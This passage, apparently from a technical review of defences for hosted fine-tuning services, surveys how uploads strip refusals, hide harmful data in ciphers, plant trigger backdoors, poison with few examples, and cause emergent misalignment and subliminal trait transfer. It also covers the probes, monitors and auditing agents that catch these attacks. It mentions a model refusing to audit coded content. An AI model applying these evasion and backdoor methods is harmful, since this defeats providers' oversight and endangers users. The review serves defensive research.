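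The benefit of starting an answer with a refusal depends on how strongly the model ties the rest of the answer to its opening. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested this on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their refusals after training on a hundred Alpaca examples. Starting each answer with a refusal cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with extensive extra safety training, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with little extra safety training.

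Yoon and colleagues describe a variant in which the original model writes the opening and the fine-tuned model continues. This variant has the same weakness and also requires the provider to run a second model. Checking the finished answer avoids the problem, because the check doesn't depend on how the answer began.

Current language models can spot some of these arrangements in training data. Yoon and colleagues gave examples of each kind to OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged none of them, and to five language models, with instructions to look for implicit malicious intent.

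| Kind of harmless data | Share flagged by the five language models |
|---|---|
| Obedient persona | 100% |
| Answer format | 98–100% |
| Overfitting | 62–100% |
| Preference pairs | 0–8% |

OpenAI seems to have made similar progress. Its service blocked every overfitting job the researchers tried on the GPT-4.1 models, and they suspect OpenAI has learned to recognise the pattern. These results are good for defenders, but the researchers don't report how often the same auditors would flag an honest customer's file.

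Overfitting also leaves evidence in the training run. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on two newer small models, and the refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3-4B. They recommend that providers monitor training and limit excessive overfitting. Honest customers should lose little from such a limit, since a model that has memorised a few answers has almost nothing left to learn from them.

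Preference pairs are the hardest data to catch by reading, because an honest customer might upload the same data. Yoon and colleagues compared the average gradient of their pairs with the gradients for answering and for refusing harmful requests. The similarity was 0.158 for answering and −0.135 for refusing, so the two-anchor score would be about 0.29. The score would be about 0.06 for another kind of harmless data that the auditors also missed but that did less damage. A provider might catch the pairs by computing gradients for the preference objective itself, though Yoon and colleagues did not test this as a filter. Such a filter would also flag the honest customer's file, and rightly, since it contains the same data.

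### Old models, small files and lost usefulness

The work on selected data relies on small models, many of them old. The main results come from Llama-2, released in 2023, and results for newer models are mixed. The 76.2% that *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports for random Alpaca examples suggests that Llama-3.1-8B is even more fragile. But similar training also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged much more than refusals.

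When the same researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, the attack success rate after training on a hundred examples was only 2.4%, and the MMLU score barely changed. Kim and colleagues' criticism of poor training settings seems to apply here.

LoRA is not a dependable safeguard, however. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports an attack success rate of 44.8% for Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Li and colleagues also used LoRA and 5,000 Alpaca examples, but their Llama-3.2-3B refused more harmful requests than before (95%, up from 82%). They made one pass over the data and the other team made five, which may explain some of the difference. With preference pairs, Yoon and colleagues measured a higher attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA (84.6%) than without it (63.3%). There is therefore strong evidence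 that harmless preference pairs can weaken a commercial model, but none yet for examples picked by gradient.

A second doubt is whether such small files would escape notice, because a customer who trains for several passes on a hundred miscellaneous questions doesn't look like a business automating a task. Guan and colleagues raised this objection to He and colleagues' work and tested larger files. Twenty outliers among 2,000 examples from Dolly still made Llama-2 noticeably more harmful, especially when training used small batches. He and colleagues also found much less damage with larger batches, so a provider could reduce the risk by setting a minimum batch size.

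The damage can also outlast later training on a genuine task. Guan and colleagues trained a model on their outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions, and its average harmfulness score was still between 2.8 and 3.4, compared with 1.3 without the outliers. The effect of the examples chosen by the two-anchor score wore off faster, leaving average harmfulness between 1.6 and 2.1. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model repeatedly should therefore check earlier uploads as well as the latest, and repeat the safety test each time.

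Training that removes a model's refusals may also make it too poor at other tasks for anyone to want it, but this drop in usefulness would not help a provider recognise a dangerous file. Llama-2's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness, fell from 5.40 to 3.85 after training on a hundred outliers from Alpaca. It also fell after training on a hundred random examples (to 3.61) and on the whole dataset (to 3.92), so the choice of outliers did not cause the drop. Training on preference pairs did less harm to general ability. Afterwards, GPT-4o followed detailed instructions less accurately (82.3%, down from 91.1%) but did better at school maths (92.2%, up from 86.3%).

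## Hidden harmful content and hidden triggers

Some uploads contain harmful material that the customer has concealed, unlike the harmless examples discussed so far. Customers can get this material past reviewers and data filters by encoding it, embedding it in harmless text or diluting it in a large file. They can also train the model to comply with harmful requests only when the input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. The model refuses harmful requests without the cue, so it passes a post-training safety test that doesn't include it.

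A single fine-tuning job can both hide harmful content and install a hidden trigger. If the model learns to give harmful answers only in a secret code, the code disguises the training data and also acts as the trigger. Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* that a fine-tuned GPT-4 acted on 99% of encoded harmful requests and refused every harmful request in plain text.

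### Noticing that text is in code

When Halawi and colleagues submitted their harmful examples unencoded, OpenAI's filter flagged 99% of them and OpenAI rejected the job. The filter missed the encoded versions only because it could not decode them.

A provider can notice that a conversation is unreadable without breaking the code. It could ask a capable language model to look for coded messages. This is better than rejecting everything that isn't English, which would turn away customers who work in other languages and miss codes that hide a message inside ordinary-looking prose.

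In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with three others. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B on ordinary tasks and on seven codes, then sent harmful requests in code to the models trained on codes. Five of the codes scrambled characters, and two hid the message in prose. The table shows the share of these requests that each monitor caught.

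| Monitor | Five character codes | First prose code | Second prose code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Claude, told to reject coded messages | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, told the same | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Probe on internal activations | 96.8–100% | 100% | 99.3% |

Telling a monitor to reject coded messages was enough to handle the character codes. Prose codes were harder, and Claude missed more than half of the requests in one of them. On the ordinary fine-tuned models, Claude judged at least 97.6% of requests correctly for six of the seven datasets, but only 83.0% for the seventh, a set of general questions. The probe was right on at least 99.6% of requests for all seven.

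Every coded request in the test was harmful, so a monitor that rejected all coded text would have scored 100%. The results don't show whether any of these monitors can distinguish a harmful coded message from a harmless one. This hardly matters to a provider that bans coded conversations, but a provider whose customers use unusual notations would have to measure how often a monitor flagged harmless messages before relying on it.

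### Reading the code

A provider could use the fine-tuned model to read the code, since the customer has taught it how. Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 to judge its own coded answers, and it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, while the original GPT-4 flagged 4.2%. But the customer can also teach the model to approve harmful text or to refuse to make safety judgements. A provider should therefore act on a flag from the fine-tuned model, but not treat the absence of a flag as evidence of safety.

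A separate model that works out the code would be more trustworthy. In 2024, GPT-4 could not work out either of the two codes that Halawi and colleagues tried, even with 25 examples. By 2025, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could learn both from the uploaded training data. The agent then wrote harmful requests in the code, sent them to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and decoded the replies. In one audit, the original model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. A harmful answer is much better evidence than an odd-looking file because it shows what the customer's data taught the model to do.

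The prose code was still harder for the agent, which had to keep track of word order over a longer text. Stronger models should read such codes more easily, but they can also learn harder ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not effectively learn the code that GPT-4 learned. Youstra and colleagues likewise found that larger models lost less of their reasoning ability when they worked in code. The researchers dropped two codes that were more secure from their comparison because the 70-billion-parameter model could not produce harmful answers in them. A sensible precaution is to audit each job with a model at least as capable as the one the customer is fine-tuning.

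The auditing model's own safeguards can stop it from examining harmful data. Egler and colleagues used Sonnet 4 because Claude Opus 4, the larger model, refused to work with explicit coded content. A provider would probably need an auditing model with different restrictions from the one it sells. The uploaded data may also contain text meant to mislead the auditor, such as a claim that the file is harmless. The researchers' attempts to distract their agent failed, but they expect a more sophisticated customer might succeed.

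### Probes for coded requests

A probe can raise an alarm without decoding anything. The one in Youstra and colleagues' comparison takes the model's activations h at a middle layer, after the last token of a request, and calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests score high. A provider can block requests that score above a threshold and send those in a range below it for review. This adds very little computation to running the model.

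A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes, but adding a single family of codes to its training data improved it a lot. The final version, trained on several fine-tuned models at once, caught 99.5% of requests in a family of codes it had never seen. This suggests a provider doesn't need to anticipate every code.

The probe monitors conversations, so it protects a model already in use and doesn't by itself stop the training job. Youstra and colleagues did not test it against customers who design their data to evade it, or against attacks in which no single training example is suspicious.

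Activations may also reveal what a coded message is about. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained to reason in a simple cipher and answer in English. The researchers read its intermediate layers with a logit lens, a tool that converts activations into the words the model would be most likely to produce at that point. They tested it on multi-step reasoning about people and places, so it may not work as well on coded answers to harmful requests. If it does, a reviewer could check whether a coded conversation is harmful before rejecting it.

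### Harm embedded in harmless examples

Harmful text embedded in a mostly harmless example is readable, but guard models block it less often, probably because they give one verdict on the whole example. A provider could split long examples into passages and check each separately, though An and colleagues, who measured the drop in blocking, did not test this. They developed a training method that reduces what the model learns from harmful words wherever they appear.

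The method, called Dual-Reference SFT, compares two reference models. One is the original aligned model, and the other is a copy that the provider has deliberately made unsafe by training it on harmful data. For each word or part of a word in an uploaded answer, let p₊ be the probability that the aligned model assigns to it and p₋ the probability that the unsafe model assigns. At the setting the researchers used, their formula multiplies that token's effect on the weights by approximately

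w = min(1, 2p₊ / (p₊ + p₋))

If both models give a token a probability of 0.3, w is 1 and the token has its normal effect. If the aligned model gives 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.19, w is 0.1, so the token has a tenth of its normal effect. The model being fine-tuned can therefore still learn the customer's task from the harmless part of an example while learning little from the harmful part.

An and colleagues embedded harmful material in school maths problems and chat summaries, then measured the attack success rate after training. They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning and with constraining an answer's first few tokens, which had protected Llama-2 on some ordinary tasks.

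| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constraint on first tokens | Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 42.2% | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 81.2% | 51.8% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 91.5% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries | 77.2% | 74.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 83.3% | 74.1% | 40.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, summaries | 90.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

The constraint does little for chat summaries, as expected, because it mainly protects the opening of an answer and the harm can be anywhere. Dual-Reference SFT did better in every case, and scored at most 2.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the customer's task. But only Llama-2 trained on maths was reasonably safe. A Gemma model that fulfils three-quarters of harmful requests is unfit for release, so the provider still needs to test the result.

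The method's main advantage is that the provider can apply it to every job without first deciding whether the file is suspicious. It also helped when the data contained nothing harmful. After training on chat summaries, Llama-2's attack success rate was 2.1% with the method and 22.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, although the gains for Gemma and Qwen were smaller. The main weakness is the unsafe reference model. If its training data didn't cover a certain kind of harm, the two references will give similar probabilities, w will stay near 1, and the model being fine-tuned will learn the harmful text. The provider must also store the deliberately unsafe model securely.

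### Why a fixed safety test misses a trigger

Qi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests, pairing those that contained a cue with harmful answers and those without it with refusals. They then tested the model on their usual 330 requests, with and without the cue.

| Model | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain requests | 1.8% |
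| After a hundred openly harmful examples, plain requests | 91.8% |
| After training with the cue, plain requests | 4.2% |
| After training with the cue, requests containing it | 63.3% |

A provider that tested only plain requests would see the rate of harmful answers rise from 1.8% to 4.2%, a smaller increase than ordinary data such as Alpaca can cause. Testing thousands more plain requests would make the 4.2% more precise, but it wouldn't measure the danger, which is how often the model gives harmful answers when the cue is added to a request. Guessing the cue is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion three-word phrases.

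Testing a model with a cue similar to the real one doesn't reveal much either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. One of their models refused every plain harmful request and complied with 96% of those that contained the cue. When the requests contained a similar but incorrect cue, it refused 93% of them.

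The same model looked overcautious, refusing 39% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a model fine-tuned without any harmful answers. It also scored higher on general knowledge and reasoning than the model trained on the clean file, so a provider would have had no reason to suspect a trigger from either its safety or its capability scores.

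### Testing with cues from the upload

The provider has an advantage over an outside tester because it has the training file, which must contain the cue or at least examples of it. As with personas, the provider can test the model with the system prompts and formats in the upload, but it should also try any unusual phrases that recur. Qi and colleagues' file would also have shown similar harmful requests being refused in some examples and answered in others. A provider auditing the whole dataset could group such requests and look for differences between those refused and those answered.

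Egler and colleagues' agent tests models in roughly this way. It can add a phrase from the training data to each request in a standard set of harmful requests, or encode all the requests and decode the model's answers into English. In one audit, it identified the exact trigger and reported that the model ignored its safety training when a request began with it. Adapting the tests to the training file raised the agent's detection rate from 35.6% to 47.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

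Li and colleagues define triggers as conditional patterns, which can be a subject or a language as well as a string of characters. An and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests that appeared alone but answer them alongside questions from the customer's ordinary task, in this case maths. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2 fulfilled 1.8% of harmful requests without such a question and 85.5% with one. Any maths problem could serve as the cue, so no single phrase would stand out in the file. The provider could still expose the behaviour by placing its test requests among typical examples from the upload.

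Dual-Reference SFT reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled when the cue was present to 26.3% for Llama-2, and from 91.2% to 19.6% for Gemma. With a second collection of harmful material, the rates were still 49.1% for Llama-2 and 38.5% for Gemma. Weakening a trigger during training is useful, but a model that still fulfils about a fifth or more of harmful requests when the cue is present shouldn't pass.

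Whether triggers that involve language work seems to depend on the model. Earlier work reported that a trigger that carries over from one language to another was almost perfectly effective in larger models, but when Li and colleagues tried to reproduce it in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it failed completely. A provider therefore can't rule out a kind of trigger for its large models by testing a small one.

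A provider that never finds the trigger can still catch harmful answers when someone uses it, because a filter on live conversations only needs to recognise that an answer is harmful. The filter can't do this if the fine-tuning job also taught the model to answer in code, so a monitor for coded messages is worth running even on models that passed every test.

### How few harmful examples are enough

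Poisoned data consists of harmful examples planted in a training set. Souly and colleagues found that the number of these examples matters far more than their share of the set, which is the measure researchers used to use. Their largest experiments tested pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

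The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. The researchers used OpenAI's service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when it saw a cue, with files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With every file size, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the cue work more than 80% of the time. How often a cue made Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more of them than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models differently.

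The researchers fitted a formula to the language-switching results, where n is the number of examples in the file and b the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

For the success rate to stay the same as the file grows, 0.9^b × ln(n/2) must stay constant. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, ln(n/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, so the number of poisoned examples, b, must rise by ln(10.8/6.2)/ln(1/0.9), or about five. The corresponding formula for Llama gives about three, so adding 99,000 clean examples offers almost no protection in either case.

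The formula is better for this comparison than for predicting exact numbers. It predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than were needed in the experiments, possibly because the published constants are rounded. Souly and colleagues also warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

If a provider reads only a sample of a file, a fixed number of harmful examples becomes harder to find as the file grows. The table assumes that a file contains 50 harmful examples and that a reviewer recognises any of them on sight.

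| Examples in the file | Harmful share | Chance of finding one in 20 random examples | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 65% | about 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | about 580 |
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 1% | about 5,800 |

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 50 planted examples, a reviewer has to read about 6% of the file, whatever its size (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). A fixed number of examples therefore won't be enough for every customer's file. For large files, software has to check every example, as the summarising models did for Egler and colleagues' agent.

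The findings are also a reason not to accept a file because only a small percentage of it is flagged. A 1% limit would allow 1,000 harmful examples in a file of 100,000, many times the number needed in the experiments. A limit on the number of flagged examples would also be hard to use, because a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about 1,000 in that file, and the 50 harmful ones would be hard to find among them. A more capable model could review the flagged examples, which would take far less compute than running it on the whole file.

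A lower learning rate makes poisoning harder but doesn't prevent it. In files of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. Capping the learning rate would give a provider some protection and also reduce the accidental damage from ordinary data.

### Removing a trigger after training

A provider may be able to weaken a trigger without finding the cue. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German in response to a cue and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About a hundred such examples reduced the cue's success rate to below 30%. Training on unrelated clean data was much less efficient, taking about 100,000 examples to remove a trigger from Llama-3.1-8B almost completely.

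The equivalent for harmful answers would be extra training on refusals, and the timing probably matters. Qi and colleagues' training file already included refusals, which taught the model to give harmful answers only when a request contained the cue. A provider that mixes refusals into every upload might therefore help to hide a trigger it doesn't know about. Training on refusals after the customer's data seems more promising, although the language-switching experiment is only indirect evidence for this.

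Repair may also be harder in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which triggers survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. After any repair, the provider should repeat the tests with cues from the upload, because the model would have passed a plain safety test even before the repair.

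## Mildly bad or meaningless data with broad effects

Some data teaches a model much worse behaviour than it contains, unlike a concealed upload, which, once decoded, shows roughly what the model will learn. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or poor advice on one subject, produces harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from text unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers.

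### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them. Dubiński and colleagues, who later reused the data, describe fine-tuned models that praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

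Betley's team also trained models on two control files. The first kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code. The second, the educational version, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that each user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither file caused broad misalignment in their tests.

The educational result matters more because it shows that the code alone was not the cause. Betley's team suggested that the model learns from what an answer implies about the assistant, and that malice is the easiest explanation for giving a trusting user flawed code without warning.

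Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in this control when they trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational file. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions had a similar classroom framing. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases, and GPT-4o trained on the educational file reached only 0.3%. Stating a legitimate purpose seems to remove most of the effect, but not always all of it.

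### How often it happens

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions its researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with broader tests, on which deception rose by 23.1 percentage points.

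Schreiber and Goldstein had less success inducing misalignment in 12 open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, and Qwen scored about one point lower. Three other models showed the effect in only one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are both very large, and Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size makes a model more susceptible.

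Insecure code may, however, be a weak cause of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% misalignment after training on medical data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment. The worst affected model had only 14 billion parameters. If training on insecure code doesn't misalign a provider's model, the provider therefore still knows little about how training on bad medical advice would affect it.

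Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the misalignment comes largely from overtraining, because their models learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early and still keep at least 90% of the learning on the task. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they couldn't access, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

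A hosted provider controls both settings, but it would struggle to tell when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein found the stopping point by comparing each model with one trained on secure answers to the same requests, and a customer's file doesn't come with a corrected version. Early stopping also may not prevent all of the broad effects. Under adversarial prompts, their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

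### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for a provider to spot.

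To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after training and took the thousand that had risen most on a set of test questions. They then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations x while the model writes:

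x′ = x + αd

The most influential feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned when α was positive and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when α was negative. In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

The researchers' explanation, which resembles the one for the Hitler persona, is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad car repair advice strengthens a malicious one along with its other habits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the part about pretraining. It found that persona directions form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

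The model's default character also weakens. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, the feature that fell most was associated with the model's usual assistant manner. Restoring it by steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

A provider can use the toxic persona feature to detect a problem before it appears in the model's answers. The change in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the 2025 study from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect data, the activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the model's answers at about 25% incorrect data for health and 75% for code. A provider already has the model's activations, but to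 use this signal it also needs a sparse autoencoder for that model, which takes considerable work to build.

### How far corrective training reaches

Reversing the misalignment took little training. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code back to 0%. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level.

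Two later results make this look less reassuring. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples also seemed to repair models at once, but the change depended largely on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. This clearly removed most of the misalignment, but a little remained. The model's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% on plain questions but was still about 0.4% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, as in the original training.

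Mixing good data into the same file is much less effective. When the file was 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% under the coding prompt (31.2% for GPT-4.1). Dilution had mostly made the general misalignment depend on a trigger that nobody had planted on purpose.

### Why a refusal test can miss it

Losing refusals makes a model comply with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment may make it give harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question. An emergently misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests.

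The two faults can occur separately. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before fine-tuning, this model misbehaved in a few narrow areas but was not generally malicious. After training on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. So emergent misalignment can't just be a loss of safety training.

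Domingues and colleagues measured both faults in the same models. If r is the rate of some misbehaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, a model whose rate of deceptive answers rose from 60% to 77% would score about 0.43. The figures below are averages over the 13 datasets, and the overall shift covers eight kinds of misbehaviour.

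| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.11 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | +0.9 |
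| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Both Gemma-3 models refused slightly more often after training but were much more deceptive, so a test that only counted refusals would have recorded an improvement. Judging the content of answers to dangerous requests would have caught the change in Ministral, but probably not in Gemma-4-31B, which changed almost entirely in its honesty.

Some individual jobs may have lost more refusals than the averages show, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The two newest models were the least affected, but this result may not hold up. For Qwen3.8-27B, the likely reason is that the LoRA training reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers, so it may have had less influence on this model than on the others.

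A provider that wants to detect emergent misalignment has to ask ordinary questions as well as harmful ones, and judge honesty and advice as well as compliance. It also needs more than a handful of questions. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers on the eight questions from the original study, although their answers had become more discriminatory. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how badly it will answer afterwards, which offers some help with choosing questions.

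### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it to love cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. They train a student, the same model without the prompt, on about 10,000 of these sequences. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

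The trait can also be misalignment, but there is much less evidence about dangerous traits because most of the later research uses harmless preferences, such as for animals and colours. Even a more capable reviewer would find nothing in such a file, because the meaning of the text doesn't carry the trait.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student come from the same base model, and an idealised calculation shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights θ + δ. Write q(a) for ∇ log p(a; θ), the direction that makes answer a more likely. If the answers came from the student itself, the average weight change would be zero, as in the earlier calculation. The teacher's answers have slightly different probabilities:

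p(a; θ + δ) ≈ p(a; θ) (1 + ⟨δ, q(a)⟩)

Training on them with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights, on average, by

Δ ≈ η Σₐ p(a; θ) ⟨δ, q(a)⟩ q(a)

To see whether this change points towards the teacher, take its inner product with δ:

⟨δ, Δ⟩ ≈ η Σₐ p(a; θ) ⟨δ, q(a)⟩² ≥ 0

A sum of squares can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student has a different base model, its gradients aren't related to δ in this way, so the result is no longer a sum of squares and can have either sign. The calculation doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, and it doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt.

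The need for a shared base model reduces the threat to a hosted service. Customers can't download GPT-4.1, so they can't make a misaligned copy of it elsewhere to generate the numbers. They would have to run the teacher on the provider's own service, where the provider might notice the prompt or the earlier fine-tuning job that made it misaligned. The effect can still occur there. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A service that fine-tunes open-weight models lacks this protection because anyone can download the base model.

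The condition is also looser than it first appeared. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different architectures when the teacher writes natural language, and that most early attempts may have failed because they used numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that traits can transfer between models if the questions cover a broad enough range of subjects. An honest customer who trains on another model's answers could therefore import some of its traits by accident.

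Testing a student only for the teacher's exact trait may miss what the student learned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour from a set of 30 and found that students often came to prefer a related colour instead.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can pass on a trait without any text written by the teacher. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden trait scored the student's own answers, and the student picked up the trait from the scores. The provider would therefore need to examine the customer's grader as well as the data. A grader can also cause emergent misalignment more directly, by rewarding wrong answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced it this way in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

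### Screening data by its predicted effect

If the text doesn't show the danger, a provider can try to predict what training on it would do. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to do this without a sparse autoencoder. An automated process has the model write answers with and without a trait such as "evil" or "sycophancy" (insincere flattery), then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets to get a direction v. Leong and colleagues built their probe for harmful requests in much the same way.

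A training example can then be scored by how much further its answer lies along v than the model's usual behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the projection difference. If h(a) is the average activation on the uploaded answer and h(b) the average on the answer the model would have written itself, the score is

projection difference = ⟨h(a) − h(b), v⟩ / |v|

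Anthropic tested the method on two small open models and a large public collection of real conversations. Training on high-scoring examples produced more of the trait than training on random ones, and training on low-scoring examples usually produced less. This remained true after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait. The method also identified examples that neither people nor the language model had flagged, such as those in which the assistant answered a vague question anyway. Training on these encouraged the model to make things up.

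The score only measures traits that someone has defined. Related work suggests that it should also work best when computed with the model being fine-tuned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to estimate how much each example contributed to misalignment. Filtering on these scores could strengthen or weaken the effect, and they were most useful for the model that had computed them. A simpler rating of how harmful each example looked also picked out important examples, so reading the data still has some value.

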